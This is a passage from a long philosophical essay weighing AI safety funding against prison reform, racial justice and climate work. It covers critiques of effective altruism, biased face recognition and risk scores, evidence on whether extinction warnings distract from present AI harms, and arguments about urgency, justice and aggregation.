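4. So they can't judge whether a movement against it is succeeding, and have no authority to rank it below malaria nets or AI safety.

She developed the argument in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, published in Radical Philosophy in 2021. It starts from a familiar complaint that effective altruists prefer whatever is easy to measure. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. In 2019 it gave high ratings to eight farmed-animal groups, six of which worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in its estimates of short-term improvements than in those of long-term change to the system.

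Crary thinks better measurement would not fully solve this problem. Drawing on the Oxford philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, she argues that some facts are visible only to people with the right sensitivity. A passer-by who sees a policeman politely asking a young man for his papers may think nothing of it, while someone who knows it is the fifth time this month sees harassment. Crary adds that oppressive institutions work partly by hiding the suffering they cause, so a supposedly neutral view will tend to protect them.

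Crary takes from Foot the idea that doing good is one aim within morality among others, such as giving people what we owe them. Suppose you owe a comfortable neighbour $100 and could give it to a hungry stranger instead. If paying the debt is right, Crary would say that the result is morally best, and that there is no separate total of good by which the world is worse off. Without such a total, "doing the most good" has no clear meaning.

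The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer answer that effective altruists can use history, sociology and political theory to assess whole movements. In one such study, the economists Douglas Almond, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone found that Black infant deaths in Mississippi fell sharply in the years after federal civil rights law opened white hospitals to Black patients. A donor in 1960 couldn't have predicted the number of lives saved, but could have asked how much harm segregated hospitals were doing and how likely the civil rights movement was to integrate them.

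Crary replies that richer evidence doesn't help people who then turn it into an impartial total. Justice movements try to change a society's norms, and she thinks it is confused to judge that work only by its causal effects. In *Open to Debate*, Crary (2024) says that effective altruists often dismiss these movements as ineffective but "lack the resources" to make that judgment.

The weak step is the inference that impartiality makes people blind to racial injustice. A judge with no stake in a case can spend months learning its history, and so can someone who counts every person equally. Sebo and Singer are therefore right that nothing stops effective altruists from understanding segregation, even if they often haven't tried. Reviewing *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, an essay collection that Crary helped to edit, Weltman finds a similar gap in the opening chapter, where an activist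 argues that only people who know Black communities can judge her work. Weltman can't tell whether the activist rejects the principle of preferring what works or just disputes the facts about what does. If outreach through Black churches works better than leaflets, an effective altruist who learns this should fund it.

But Crary is right that a total of welfare leaves out the wrong itself. Imagine two prisoners who suffer equally, one guilty and one framed by the police. Their cases count equally in the total, unless the framing has further effects such as public distrust. Knowing more about the second man's case doesn't change how much it counts.

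One can correct for this by giving unjust suffering extra weight, as in the comparison of prison reform with bednets. Sempere estimates that spending $1 million on closing Rikers gains about 1,200 healthy years. The figures for AI below are again based on the assumptions that $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk and that each person saved would have lived another 40 years.

| Risk from AI | Healthy years from $1 million on AI | Weight on unjust suffering that makes Rikers equal |
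|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32,800 | 27 times |
| 1% | 3,280 | 2.7 times |
| 0.1% | 328 | None needed (Rikers is ahead) |

Sempere's range for Rikers is wide, so the weights could easily be several times too high or too low. But someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks suffering from injustice is three times as bad as other suffering should prefer the Rikers campaign. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would need to give injustice an extraordinary weight to reach the same conclusion.

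Crary would object that a multiplier is the wrong way to represent an injustice. She may be right, but a funder with $1 million still has to choose between Rikers and AI safety, and often between two justice movements as well. Crary doesn't explain how to make that choice, and her view offers no way to settle disagreements between people with the right sensitivity. Her argument is a good reason to distrust a ranking that ignores injustice, but not a reason to put prison reform or racial justice first.

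### Faulty matches and risk scores

American police use face recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs. In January 2020 police near Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches after the software wrongly matched him to a shop's security video. They held him for 30 hours. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking that she had nothing to do with. By that August six people had publicly reported wrongful arrests based on face recognition, and all six were Black. The Washington Post had counted at least eight by January 2025. That count is now almost two years old, and it was probably too low even then, since police often don't tell defendants that the software was used to identify them.

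In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. In database searches, which is how the police use the software, false matches were most common for Black women.

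Williams's case shows how much a dollar value for time in jail can leave out. At Open Philanthropy's figure of $100,000 for a year in jail, his 30 hours were worth $342. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 to settle his lawsuit, nearly 900 times as much. A settlement also reflects what a jury might have awarded, so it isn't a clean measure of the harm. A defender of welfare sums can add his fear, his young daughters' distress at watching the arrest, and his neighbours' loss of trust in the police, but I doubt that these harms account for most of the gap. Much of it reflects the belief that the city had wronged him and owed him something for it.

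Eight arrests are very few in a country with about 2 million people behind bars, so the problem would rank near the bottom by scale. But it is unusually easy to reduce. In the settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone because of a facial recognition match alone, a rule that protects everyone in the city.

Many more people encounter the risk scores that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In a 2016 study of one such score, COMPAS, the news organisation ProPublica followed thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years.

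| Outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not rearrested whom COMPAS had labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those rearrested whom COMPAS had labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those labelled higher risk whom police later rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the first two rows, which show that COMPAS made harsher mistakes about Black defendants. The company that made COMPAS pointed to the third row, which shows that a "higher risk" label meant about the same for both groups.

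Both descriptions are accurate. In a hypothetical case with two groups of 1,000 defendants, police will rearrest 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. A risk score labels 60% of those people high-risk in each group, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct. In the first group, it labels 300 people correctly and 200 wrongly, so 40% of the 500 people who will not be rearrested get a high-risk label. In the second, it labels 180 correctly and 120 wrongly, so 17% of the 700 people who will not be rearrested get one. As long as rearrest rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no score can be equally reliable for both groups and make equally frequent mistakes about both.

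The difference in rearrest rates has historical causes, as Crary would expect. Arrests depend on where police look as well as on who breaks the law. Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police have arrested Black Americans for it far more often. In a score that predicts rearrest, the effects of past policing can therefore look like facts about the defendant. AI safety researchers are familiar with this kind of mistake, in which designers train a system on something easy to record instead of what they care about.

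An analyst who knows the history can correct part of the problem, such as by predicting only arrests for violent crime. That supports Sebo and Singer. But we can't determine from evidence alone how many harmless Black defendants a court may detain to prevent one more crime. Someone who adds up welfare will compare the days in jail with the harm to victims, and accept the unequal mistakes if the total comes out better. Someone who thinks the state already owes these defendants fairer treatment may reject those mistakes, even if that means slightly more crime.

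## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Critics say people neglect harms such as wrongful arrests and skewed risk scores when they talk about extinction. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few weeks later, the journal *Nature* told readers in an editorial to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), the editorial compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

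Other critics have described how the diversion might work. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, attribute it to the way extinction grabs headlines. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a summary of their argument, they write that misinformation and lost privacy seem trivial next to the end of humanity. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, worries more about money and access. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety. It also says that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

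The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* made this criticism again after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. It argued that speculation about AI escaping human control helps people avoid thinking about the AI that works as instructed. Its main example is Lavender, a program that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to draw up kill lists in Gaza.

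All these critics claim that people would have done something different if they had heard less about extinction. That is an empirical claim, and it could be true of donors' budgets but false of the public's worries, or the other way round.

### What readers of extinction headlines worried about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less worried about AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about its immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from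 real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines' effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent.

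| Rating of present harms | Effect of extinction headlines, first measured | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051.

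That fall deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, because Jecker and colleagues would predict it. If extinction makes other harms look trifling, people should rate those harms as less important. But the fall did not appear again in the third study, which was larger. The published figures for that study imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Also, each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen present harm, whereas everyone in Study 3 rated the whole list, which may have reminded them why those harms matter.

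On average, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people caring about bias or lost jobs. Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully in a University of Zurich press release than in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, welcomed the study and said he had been wrong to think that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, after watching campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics benefit from each other's work on policy.

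These ratings, however, don't measure how people divide limited time among causes. Someone can rate bias, job losses and extinction eight out of ten each, but time spent campaigning on one is unavailable for the others. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other social issues, which is closer to the dispute over prisons and climate change, but the main text of their article doesn't report the results.

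Public opinion has also moved since 2024. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If people believe in the danger rather than dismiss it as science fiction, it may draw more of their attention from other worries, or it may make them more suspicious of AI in general. We can't tell which from the 2024 experiments.

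Campaigners have a practical reason to keep talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also say that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public action. If they are right, talk of extinction has influenced the public less than its supporters hope or its critics fear.

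### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' case as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects on investment, companies and politicians. The second is that if it has those effects, such talk distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

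| Claimed effect | Is it happening? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could go to both kinds of risk |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly, though academics and civil society groups also take part | Probably not, since executives already had money and power | It could |
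| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Companies have other tactics, such as stopping staff from reporting dangers | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Not in the cases examined | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

The main political example Swoboda and colleagues give is California in 2024, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, but they allow that some distraction is possible.

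Their argument about investment is convincing, because ChatGPT would have attracted money whatever anyone said about extinction. Their political evidence is weaker. A bill that fails can still use up months of a legislature's time, so Newsom's veto doesn't show that the catastrophic-risk bill had no effect on other bills. A lack of evidence that extinction talk draws attention from present harms also isn't evidence that it doesn't. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so readers may want to check the reasoning especially carefully.

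Their point about companies is less convincing now than in 2024, when they could say there was little sign of firms drawing attention to future dangers. By September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering to get rules that suit it. But Coxon attacked his own employer when he gave his warning, so it seems unlikely that the warning was a company's attempt to avoid scrutiny.

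Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one risk must come at the expense of another. They cite evidence that Grunewald gathered in 2023, after warnings about extinction suddenly became common that spring. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics were higher afterwards than before. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of general interest in AI, and most of the estimated effects on other topics were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

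Funding didn't stop either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

This evidence rules out a collapse in attention to present harms, but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT made people more interested in all AI issues, so groups working on bias might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the 2023 money may have been decided before the warnings. Grunewald admits that each piece of evidence is weak on its own.

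The clearest sign that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is the agenda of the international AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other had to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers argued that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle those other harms. That is a reasonable excuse for one summit, but the focus on existential risk still left less room to discuss present harms.

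### Worries that grow together and budgets that don't

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu told people to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and recognise the harms AI was already causing, as Scott Alexander reports in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* In a follow-up, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander asks why people hardly ever argue this way about anything else. Nobody says, for example, that we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead. People who learn about one kind of police abuse usually become more willing to believe in the other.

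Economists call two goods complements if more of one increases demand for the other, and substitutes if more of one reduces it, as when someone who buys more tea buys less coffee. Alexander thinks few concerns in public debate are substitutes, and he doubts that concerns about present and future AI are an exception. The rise of 0.18 in Hoes and Gilardi's first study suggests that the two concerns may be complements, at least for people reading the news.

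He overstates how rare such arguments are. Early in 2020 some commentators told the public to worry about flu instead of a new virus that had infected only a few thousand people. They too put a familiar harm ahead of a speculative one, and their advice turned out to be bad. Their mistake shows that "worry about what is already here" isn't a safe general rule, though it doesn't show that Acemoglu was wrong about AI. Acemoglu has since made a broader complaint, telling Fortune (2026) in August that people escalate everything about AI "because that gets attention", and that the public has trouble admitting both that the technology is capable and that it may do social damage.

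Money differs from worry because a dollar spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Alexander gives the example of a charity with a fixed budget for disability, which must choose between finding cures and helping disabled people now. He denies that AI safety involves the same tradeoff with present harms. Its money comes from people who want to prevent existential catastrophes, and if they gave up on AI, they would probably fund work on pandemics or nuclear war, not algorithmic bias.

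This is a good answer to someone who expects that money taken from AI safety would go to bias research, but it doesn't apply to every donor. Open Philanthropy funded both AI safety and prison reform from a single fortune. Other donors may be undecided between causes when they first hear about the risk of extinction.

Diverting even a little money from American criminal justice reform to AI safety could matter, because AI safety is now a much larger field. Its main funders expect their grants to grow by about $1.28 billion in 2026. If 5% of that growth would otherwise have gone to criminal justice reform, reformers would lose $64 million, about a sixth of what donors committed to them in 2022. If the share were 1%, they would lose about $13 million, or 3%. Researchers could not determine which case is closer to the truth by surveying how worried people feel.

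Careers are even more strictly limited, since a young lawyer who goes into AI policy can't also be a full-time public defender. But few people work in AI safety, roughly 1,100 as of September 2025. If one in ten of them would otherwise have worked on prisons or racial justice, those causes lost about 110 people. The loss would be serious only if the 110 included some unusually good organisers, which is possible because AI safety groups try hard to recruit talented people.

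### How to find out

Big foundations are too few for an experiment, but researchers could compare their grants over time. They would need each foundation's spending by cause for several years before and after it first funded AI safety, and the same figures for similar foundations that never did. Suppose that foundations entering AI safety each give it $10 million a year and cut their prison grants from $20 million to $16 million, while the others cut theirs from $20 million to $19 million. The extra cut is $3 million, so each dollar for AI safety has displaced 30 cents for prison reform. However, a foundation may take up AI because it has already lost interest in prisons, and this method would wrongly count that cut as displacement.

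An experiment with ordinary donors would avoid that problem. A giving platform could send a briefing on AI risk to half of its users, chosen at random, and then record everything both halves gave over the next two years. If users give prison reform an average of $100 a year, with a standard deviation of $500 because most give nothing and a few give thousands, the platform would need about 40,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a $10 fall. To study careers, an advice service with more applicants than places could choose among them by lot and ask every applicant five years later what work they do.

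Researchers studying legislatures should count the hours spent on AI's present harms, as well as their share of all the time spent on AI. If a committee spends eight of its ten hours on AI discussing present harms, and a year later spends ten of 20, the share has fallen from 80% to 50% but the time has risen by two hours. A campaigner against biased software has lost no committee time. But the extra ten hours on AI came from somewhere, so a fair study would also check whether the committee spent less time on sentencing, policing or emissions.

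Even if talk of extinction does draw attention from present harms, that doesn't settle whether it is a mistake. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% will think a legislature is right to give up some hearings on other subjects to discuss it, while someone who puts it at one in a million will think the hearings on AI are a waste of time.

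### Remedies for both

Some researchers think that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future risks should work together. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for TIME, that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The two sets of problems share some causes. Companies release systems they don't fully understand, and they train them to score well on whatever is easy to measure. In 2024 former OpenAI employees complained to the American financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning officials about dangers. A law protecting employees who give such warnings would help whether they wanted to report a biased system or one that was evading control.

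Timing is another reason to cooperate. Price cites the argument that early decisions about a technology limit later ones. A government that learns to inspect hiring software now will have inspectors, and the legal power to send them in, when more dangerous systems arrive.

But many remedies address either present harms or the risk of extinction, not both. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive text from training data, which may make a chatbot fairer without stopping a much more capable system from escaping control. Rules written to prevent extinction can also miss present harms. The California bill applied only to the largest models, and Newsom objected that smaller, specialised ones could be as dangerous. The risk scores that courts use come from programs far too small for such a law to cover.

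A remedy for one danger may increase another. Safety researchers want AI to do what its operators intend, but so does an army that uses AI to choose targets. The Nation accepts that the extinction warnings aren't mere scaremongering. It calls for nationalising AI companies, creating an international system to stop the technology spreading, and punishing people who use it to commit war crimes. Nationalisation might slow a reckless race between companies, but it would also give governments direct control of the systems that The Nation fears they will misuse.

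Loi and colleagues doubt that a partnership between work on present accountability and work on long-term safety can last. They agree that the two could in theory inform each other, but say that this stops when one partner treats a possible extinction as outweighing everything else. In their view, a longtermist will support a rule that reduces both kinds of harm, but will drop the part about bias as soon as it reduces safety at all. This is a fair objection to strong longtermism, but it doesn't apply to someone who fears AI only because it might kill people now alive.

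In their position paper, Loi and colleagues also suggest how a longtermist might come to value human rights. Violations could weaken a democracy, which could then fail to cooperate with others, and without cooperation the world could fail to prevent a catastrophe. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect this scenario because long chains of causes are harder to model, though they concede that it would take research to show how common that bias is. If they are right, fighting present abuses is also a way to reduce existential risk.

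Cooperation of this kind helps only people harmed by AI. Detroit's rule against arresting anyone on a face recognition match alone could appeal to both camps, since it keeps a person responsible for the decision. But it doesn't help a prisoner serving 30 years under an ordinary sentencing law, or a family whose harvest has failed.

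## Urgency, justice and splitting effort between causes

A prisoner serving 30 years under a bad law could fairly say that he can't wait while donors compare the cost of saving lives. Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness shows how much good the next dollar does, but not whether some people's claims should come before others'. Claims that should come first are morally urgent. People who call a claim urgent may mean that help will soon be useless, that the suffering is severe, that somebody has a wrong to stop or repair, or that we can identify the victim.

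| Sense of urgency | AI risk | Prison reform | Racial justice | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One for everybody, at an unknown date | The end of each sentence | Adults who lived under segregation are now old | No single date, but emissions stay in the air for thousands of years |
| Severity | Death, for rich and poor alike | Lost years, often with violence | Anything from insults to wrongful arrest and early death | Hunger and death, mostly among the poorest |
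| A wrong to stop or repair | Companies may be risking the lives of people who haven't agreed to it | States impose excessive sentences | Discrimination, past and present | Heavy emitters harm people who emitted little |
| Identifiable victim | None yet | Yes | Yes, such as Robert Williams | Seldom, because nobody can trace a death to particular emissions |

Prison reform and racial justice have the clearest wrongs and the most identifiable victims, while AI has the most final deadline.

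### Deadlines

Porter (2024) argues in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency* that a closing opportunity is a reason to act only if the action is worth taking anyway. Porter therefore rejects the view that urgency is simply closeness to the moment when help stops being possible. So if AI safety work does little good, a shortage of time doesn't make it a better use of money.

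A deadline can still affect which of two worthwhile things someone does first. Suppose a donor has $1 million now, expects another $1 million in five years, and wants to give one sum to AI safety and the other to prison reform. She thinks there is an even chance that somebody will build a superintelligence within five years, after which safety work will be pointless. If she gives to prison reform first, her AI money has only a 50% chance of being any use. If she gives to AI safety first, she can still free as many prisoners later, provided prison campaigns cost the same in five years.

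But they will be different prisoners. Someone who finishes his sentence in 2030 gains nothing from a campaign that starts in 2031. The donor's plan makes sense only if she is willing to help later prisoners instead of current ones. After an AI catastrophe, there might be no later group to help.

Porter thinks an urgent situation requires people to stop deliberating and commit themselves. In his example, a patient's nerves are deteriorating and each day makes more of the damage permanent. A test would show whether a drug will work, but it takes a day, so the doctor may have to prescribe the drug without being certain. People worried about AI can make the same argument to critics who want proof that a system will escape control, since the proof may come too late. The comparison is imperfect because the doctor knows her patient is ill, whereas the danger from AI is unproven. Prison reformers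 can make the argument more strongly when officials order another study of a jail that everybody knows is violent.

### Priority for the worst off

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argues that we don't judge the urgency of people's claims only by what they want. A man might willingly go hungry to build a monument to his god, but his claim on others for help with the monument is weaker than a hungry person's claim for food. Scanlon concedes that the reasons for such an objective standard seem inconclusive.

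By that standard, saving someone from an AI catastrophe is as urgent as saving someone from malaria, and more urgent than sparing someone a few months in jail. But many people also think it matters more to help those who are already badly off. Gabriel (2017), in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, imagines two programmes against extreme poverty. One helps literate men in cities and does more good in total, while the other mainly helps illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside. A donor who wants the largest gain in welfare will choose the first programme. If donors keep making that choice, they will systematically neglect the worst-off people.

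Greaves and MacAskill think the case for strong longtermism survives giving priority to the worse off. Even if we count only people now alive, this priority changes the ranking less than one might expect, because an AI catastrophe would kill the poor too. Suppose we count benefits to the worst-off tenth of the world five times as much as benefits to anyone else. Saving the average victim of an AI catastrophe then counts 1.4 times as much as it would without the weighting, so a programme that helps only the worst-off tenth gains by a factor of about 3.6 relative to preventing the catastrophe.

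On the earlier figures, the AI donation does 2.7 times as much good as the Rikers campaign if AI risk is 1%, and 27 times as much if it is 10%. Extra weight for the worst off would put the Rikers campaign ahead at 1% but not at 10%. This assumes that people in Rikers belong to the worst-off tenth. That is debatable, because they lack freedom but usually have more food and medicine than the poorest people. Priority for the worst off more clearly favours protecting poor farmers from drought.

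### Wrongs that somebody must stop or repair

Most people think our duties not to wrong others, and to put right the wrongs we have done, are stricter than our duties to do good. A driver who knocks down a cyclist, for example, should take him to hospital, even if she could spend the afternoon raising enough money to save a child abroad. Crisp and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Justice*, argue that we have a strict duty not to steal purses, but perhaps no equally strict duty to prevent other people from stealing them. They add that justice may require us to compensate people for past wrongs, whereas altruism usually concerns only the future.

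American voters elect the legislators who write sentencing laws, and taxpayers pay for the prisons. If they share responsibility for unjust sentences, they owe it to prisoners to shorten those sentences and can't treat reform as one charity among many. Heavy emitters may have a similar obligation to people who lose their harvests to climate change, and cities and companies that profited from segregation may have one to the people it harmed. This is the best argument for putting present injustices first, because it doesn't depend on whether addressing them saves the most lives per dollar.

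But a strict duty may be small. Suppose that half of the roughly 2 million people in American prisons and jails shouldn't be there, and that about 260 million adults share the blame equally. Each adult is then responsible for about a day and a half of wrongful imprisonment a year, worth about $190 at Open Philanthropy's price of $50,000 per prison-year. An American who emits 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 80 years emits 1,200 tonnes, which would cause about a twentieth of a death if 25,000 tonnes cause one. Preventing the same amount of emissions at $1–5 a tonne would cost $1,200–6,000 over a lifetime. Many people could pay both amounts and have money left for AI safety.

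But an equal share may be too little. If ten people push a car onto a man's foot and nine of them walk away, the tenth isn't excused by offering to lift a tenth of the car. A citizen whose neighbours do nothing about unjust sentences may therefore owe more than $190 a year, and a legislator who voted for those sentences certainly does.

A longtermist can reply that these duties fall on particular people and so can't set every donor's priorities. A donor in Lagos isn't responsible for American sentencing laws. Even Americans need not put justice in their own country first. Crisp and Pummer argue that we have reason to promote justice everywhere, and to promote more of it where we can. In their example, a donor who cares about justice in education could spend $60,000 on fees for a relatively poor American student at an elite university, or give it to Oxfam to build several schools for hundreds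 of girls in poorer countries. They think considerations of justice support funding the schools. They also say that if effective altruists put existential risk first, the causes that do most good may differ from those that do most for justice, depending partly on whether future people have claims of justice.

AI risk may also be a matter of justice today, because it is wrong to expose people to a serious danger without their consent. Driving is acceptable even though drivers endanger pedestrians without asking, because the risk is tiny and pedestrians benefit from roads too. A company that exposed everyone on Earth to a 10% chance of death would be doing something far worse, whatever benefits it promised. If the chance were one in a million, the company would be more like a careful driver. Whether AI companies are wronging us therefore depends on how likely AI is to kill us, which is disputed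 and also affects the rest of the comparison between causes.

Even if they are, the strictest duty to stop belongs to the people building the systems and the governments that let them. An engineer at OpenAI has a duty that a schoolteacher in Ohio doesn't, although the teacher, as a voter, has some responsibility for how her government regulates AI and whom it imprisons.

### One known victim or a small risk to everybody

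People often give more readily to help a child whose name they know than to lower a risk for thousands of strangers. Fame alone can't justify this preference, since a prisoner no journalist has written about has as strong a claim to help as one on the front page. But identifiable victims usually have much more at stake than each person who faces a small risk, and that may matter morally.

Suppose an unconscious man is lying on a railway track and a bystander can save him by stopping the train, which will make every passenger a little late. Most people think she must stop it, however many passengers there are. They refuse to aggregate, that is, to add up small losses to different people until the total outweighs one person's death. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses this example to argue that anyone who limits aggregation will have trouble accepting longtermism. Her argument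 doesn't depend on population ethics, because she assumes that future people have claims on us just as living people do.

She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research that would halve the one-in-a-million risk that each citizen of a country of 100 million people will die in an AI catastrophe. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But each patient gains a near-certainty of survival, while each citizen's risk of death falls by only one in two million. If Arthur compares people one at a time, every patient has a far stronger claim to his help than any citizen.

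Many philosophers think that harms to several people can together outweigh a greater harm to one person, if the lesser harms are serious enough. They would save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death. Curran tests whether a tiny risk of death is also serious enough. In her example, a man sees a child choking across the road, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he goes to help. Since it would be wrong for him not to help, she concludes that such small risks to many people can't add up to outweigh one person's near-certain death.

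Arthur might instead consider who would actually die because of his choice. If every citizen faced a separate risk, he could expect about 50 of them to die because he didn't donate, and their deaths would weigh as much as the patients'. But an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one. Arthur can be 99.99995% sure that funding the research will save no one, so Curran thinks Arthur couldn't justify letting the ten patients die.

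She considers the reply that real AI risk is much higher than one in a million. She answers that people in the far future have weaker claims because we can do little to change their risk, even when that risk is high. She makes an exception for actions with a reliable long-term effect, such as leaving money in trust.

Another reply is to treat a possible death like a certain one when deciding whether it is serious enough to count, and to discount it for its low probability only afterwards. The possible deaths of 100 million citizens could then outweigh those of the ten patients. But Curran points out that this rule would forbid a new flight path that saves many travellers time while exposing one islander to a tiny risk from a falling plane.

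The same test separates climate change from AI. On the earlier assumptions, $1 million prevents 200,000 tonnes of emissions at $5 a tonne, and so about eight deaths. If deaths rise steadily with emissions, the donor can expect her gift to save some people, although she will never know who they are. If the risk from AI is 10%, $1 million for AI safety gives each living person an extra one-in-ten-million chance of survival and will almost certainly save nobody. A prison campaign with a 10% chance of freeing 1,000 people might also achieve nothing, but it gives each of them a one-in-ten chance of freedom.

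Limits on aggregation therefore count heavily against a single donor choosing AI, but much less against action by governments. If governments together could reduce the risk from 10% to 5%, every living person's chance of survival would rise by five percentage points. The man in Curran's example could reasonably refuse to cross the road if crossing carried a 5% chance of death.

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* also argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, a moral theory on which our conduct must be justifiable to each person it affects. But she accepts that readers may see the conflict as a reason to reject limits on aggregation, since those limits would rule out much ordinary work to prevent natural disasters. She wants a theory on which we should save the man on the track and may also guard against catastrophe, but she suspects that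 no consistent theory allows both.

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson considers people who would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people. He uses a series of impossibility results to show that they must give up other plausible principles, and he suspects that giving up those principles is worse than accepting longtermism. He thinks critics would do better to dispute factual claims, such as the claim that we can reliably improve the far future.

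### Neglect by repetition

Always putting the far future first may be wrong, even if doing so once is reasonable. Hupfer calls this the "Far-Future Priority Objection" in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*. If donors keep choosing the distant future because it offers more expected lives per dollar, they may shift so much money that they systematically neglect people in need today, especially in poor countries.

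Longtermists usually say they don't recommend seriously harming anyone alive now. Hupfer responds by imagining a law that doesn't mention minority Group X but gradually diverts resources from it to a neighbouring group. After ten years Group X is much worse off, and she thinks we could reasonably say the law had seriously harmed it. If longtermists forbid all such harm, they must give up putting the future first. If they allow it when enough is at stake, trillions of future lives will always justify it. She thinks they must either accept the neglect of present people or find a new principle that sometimes puts those people first. She has considered several and found none that works.

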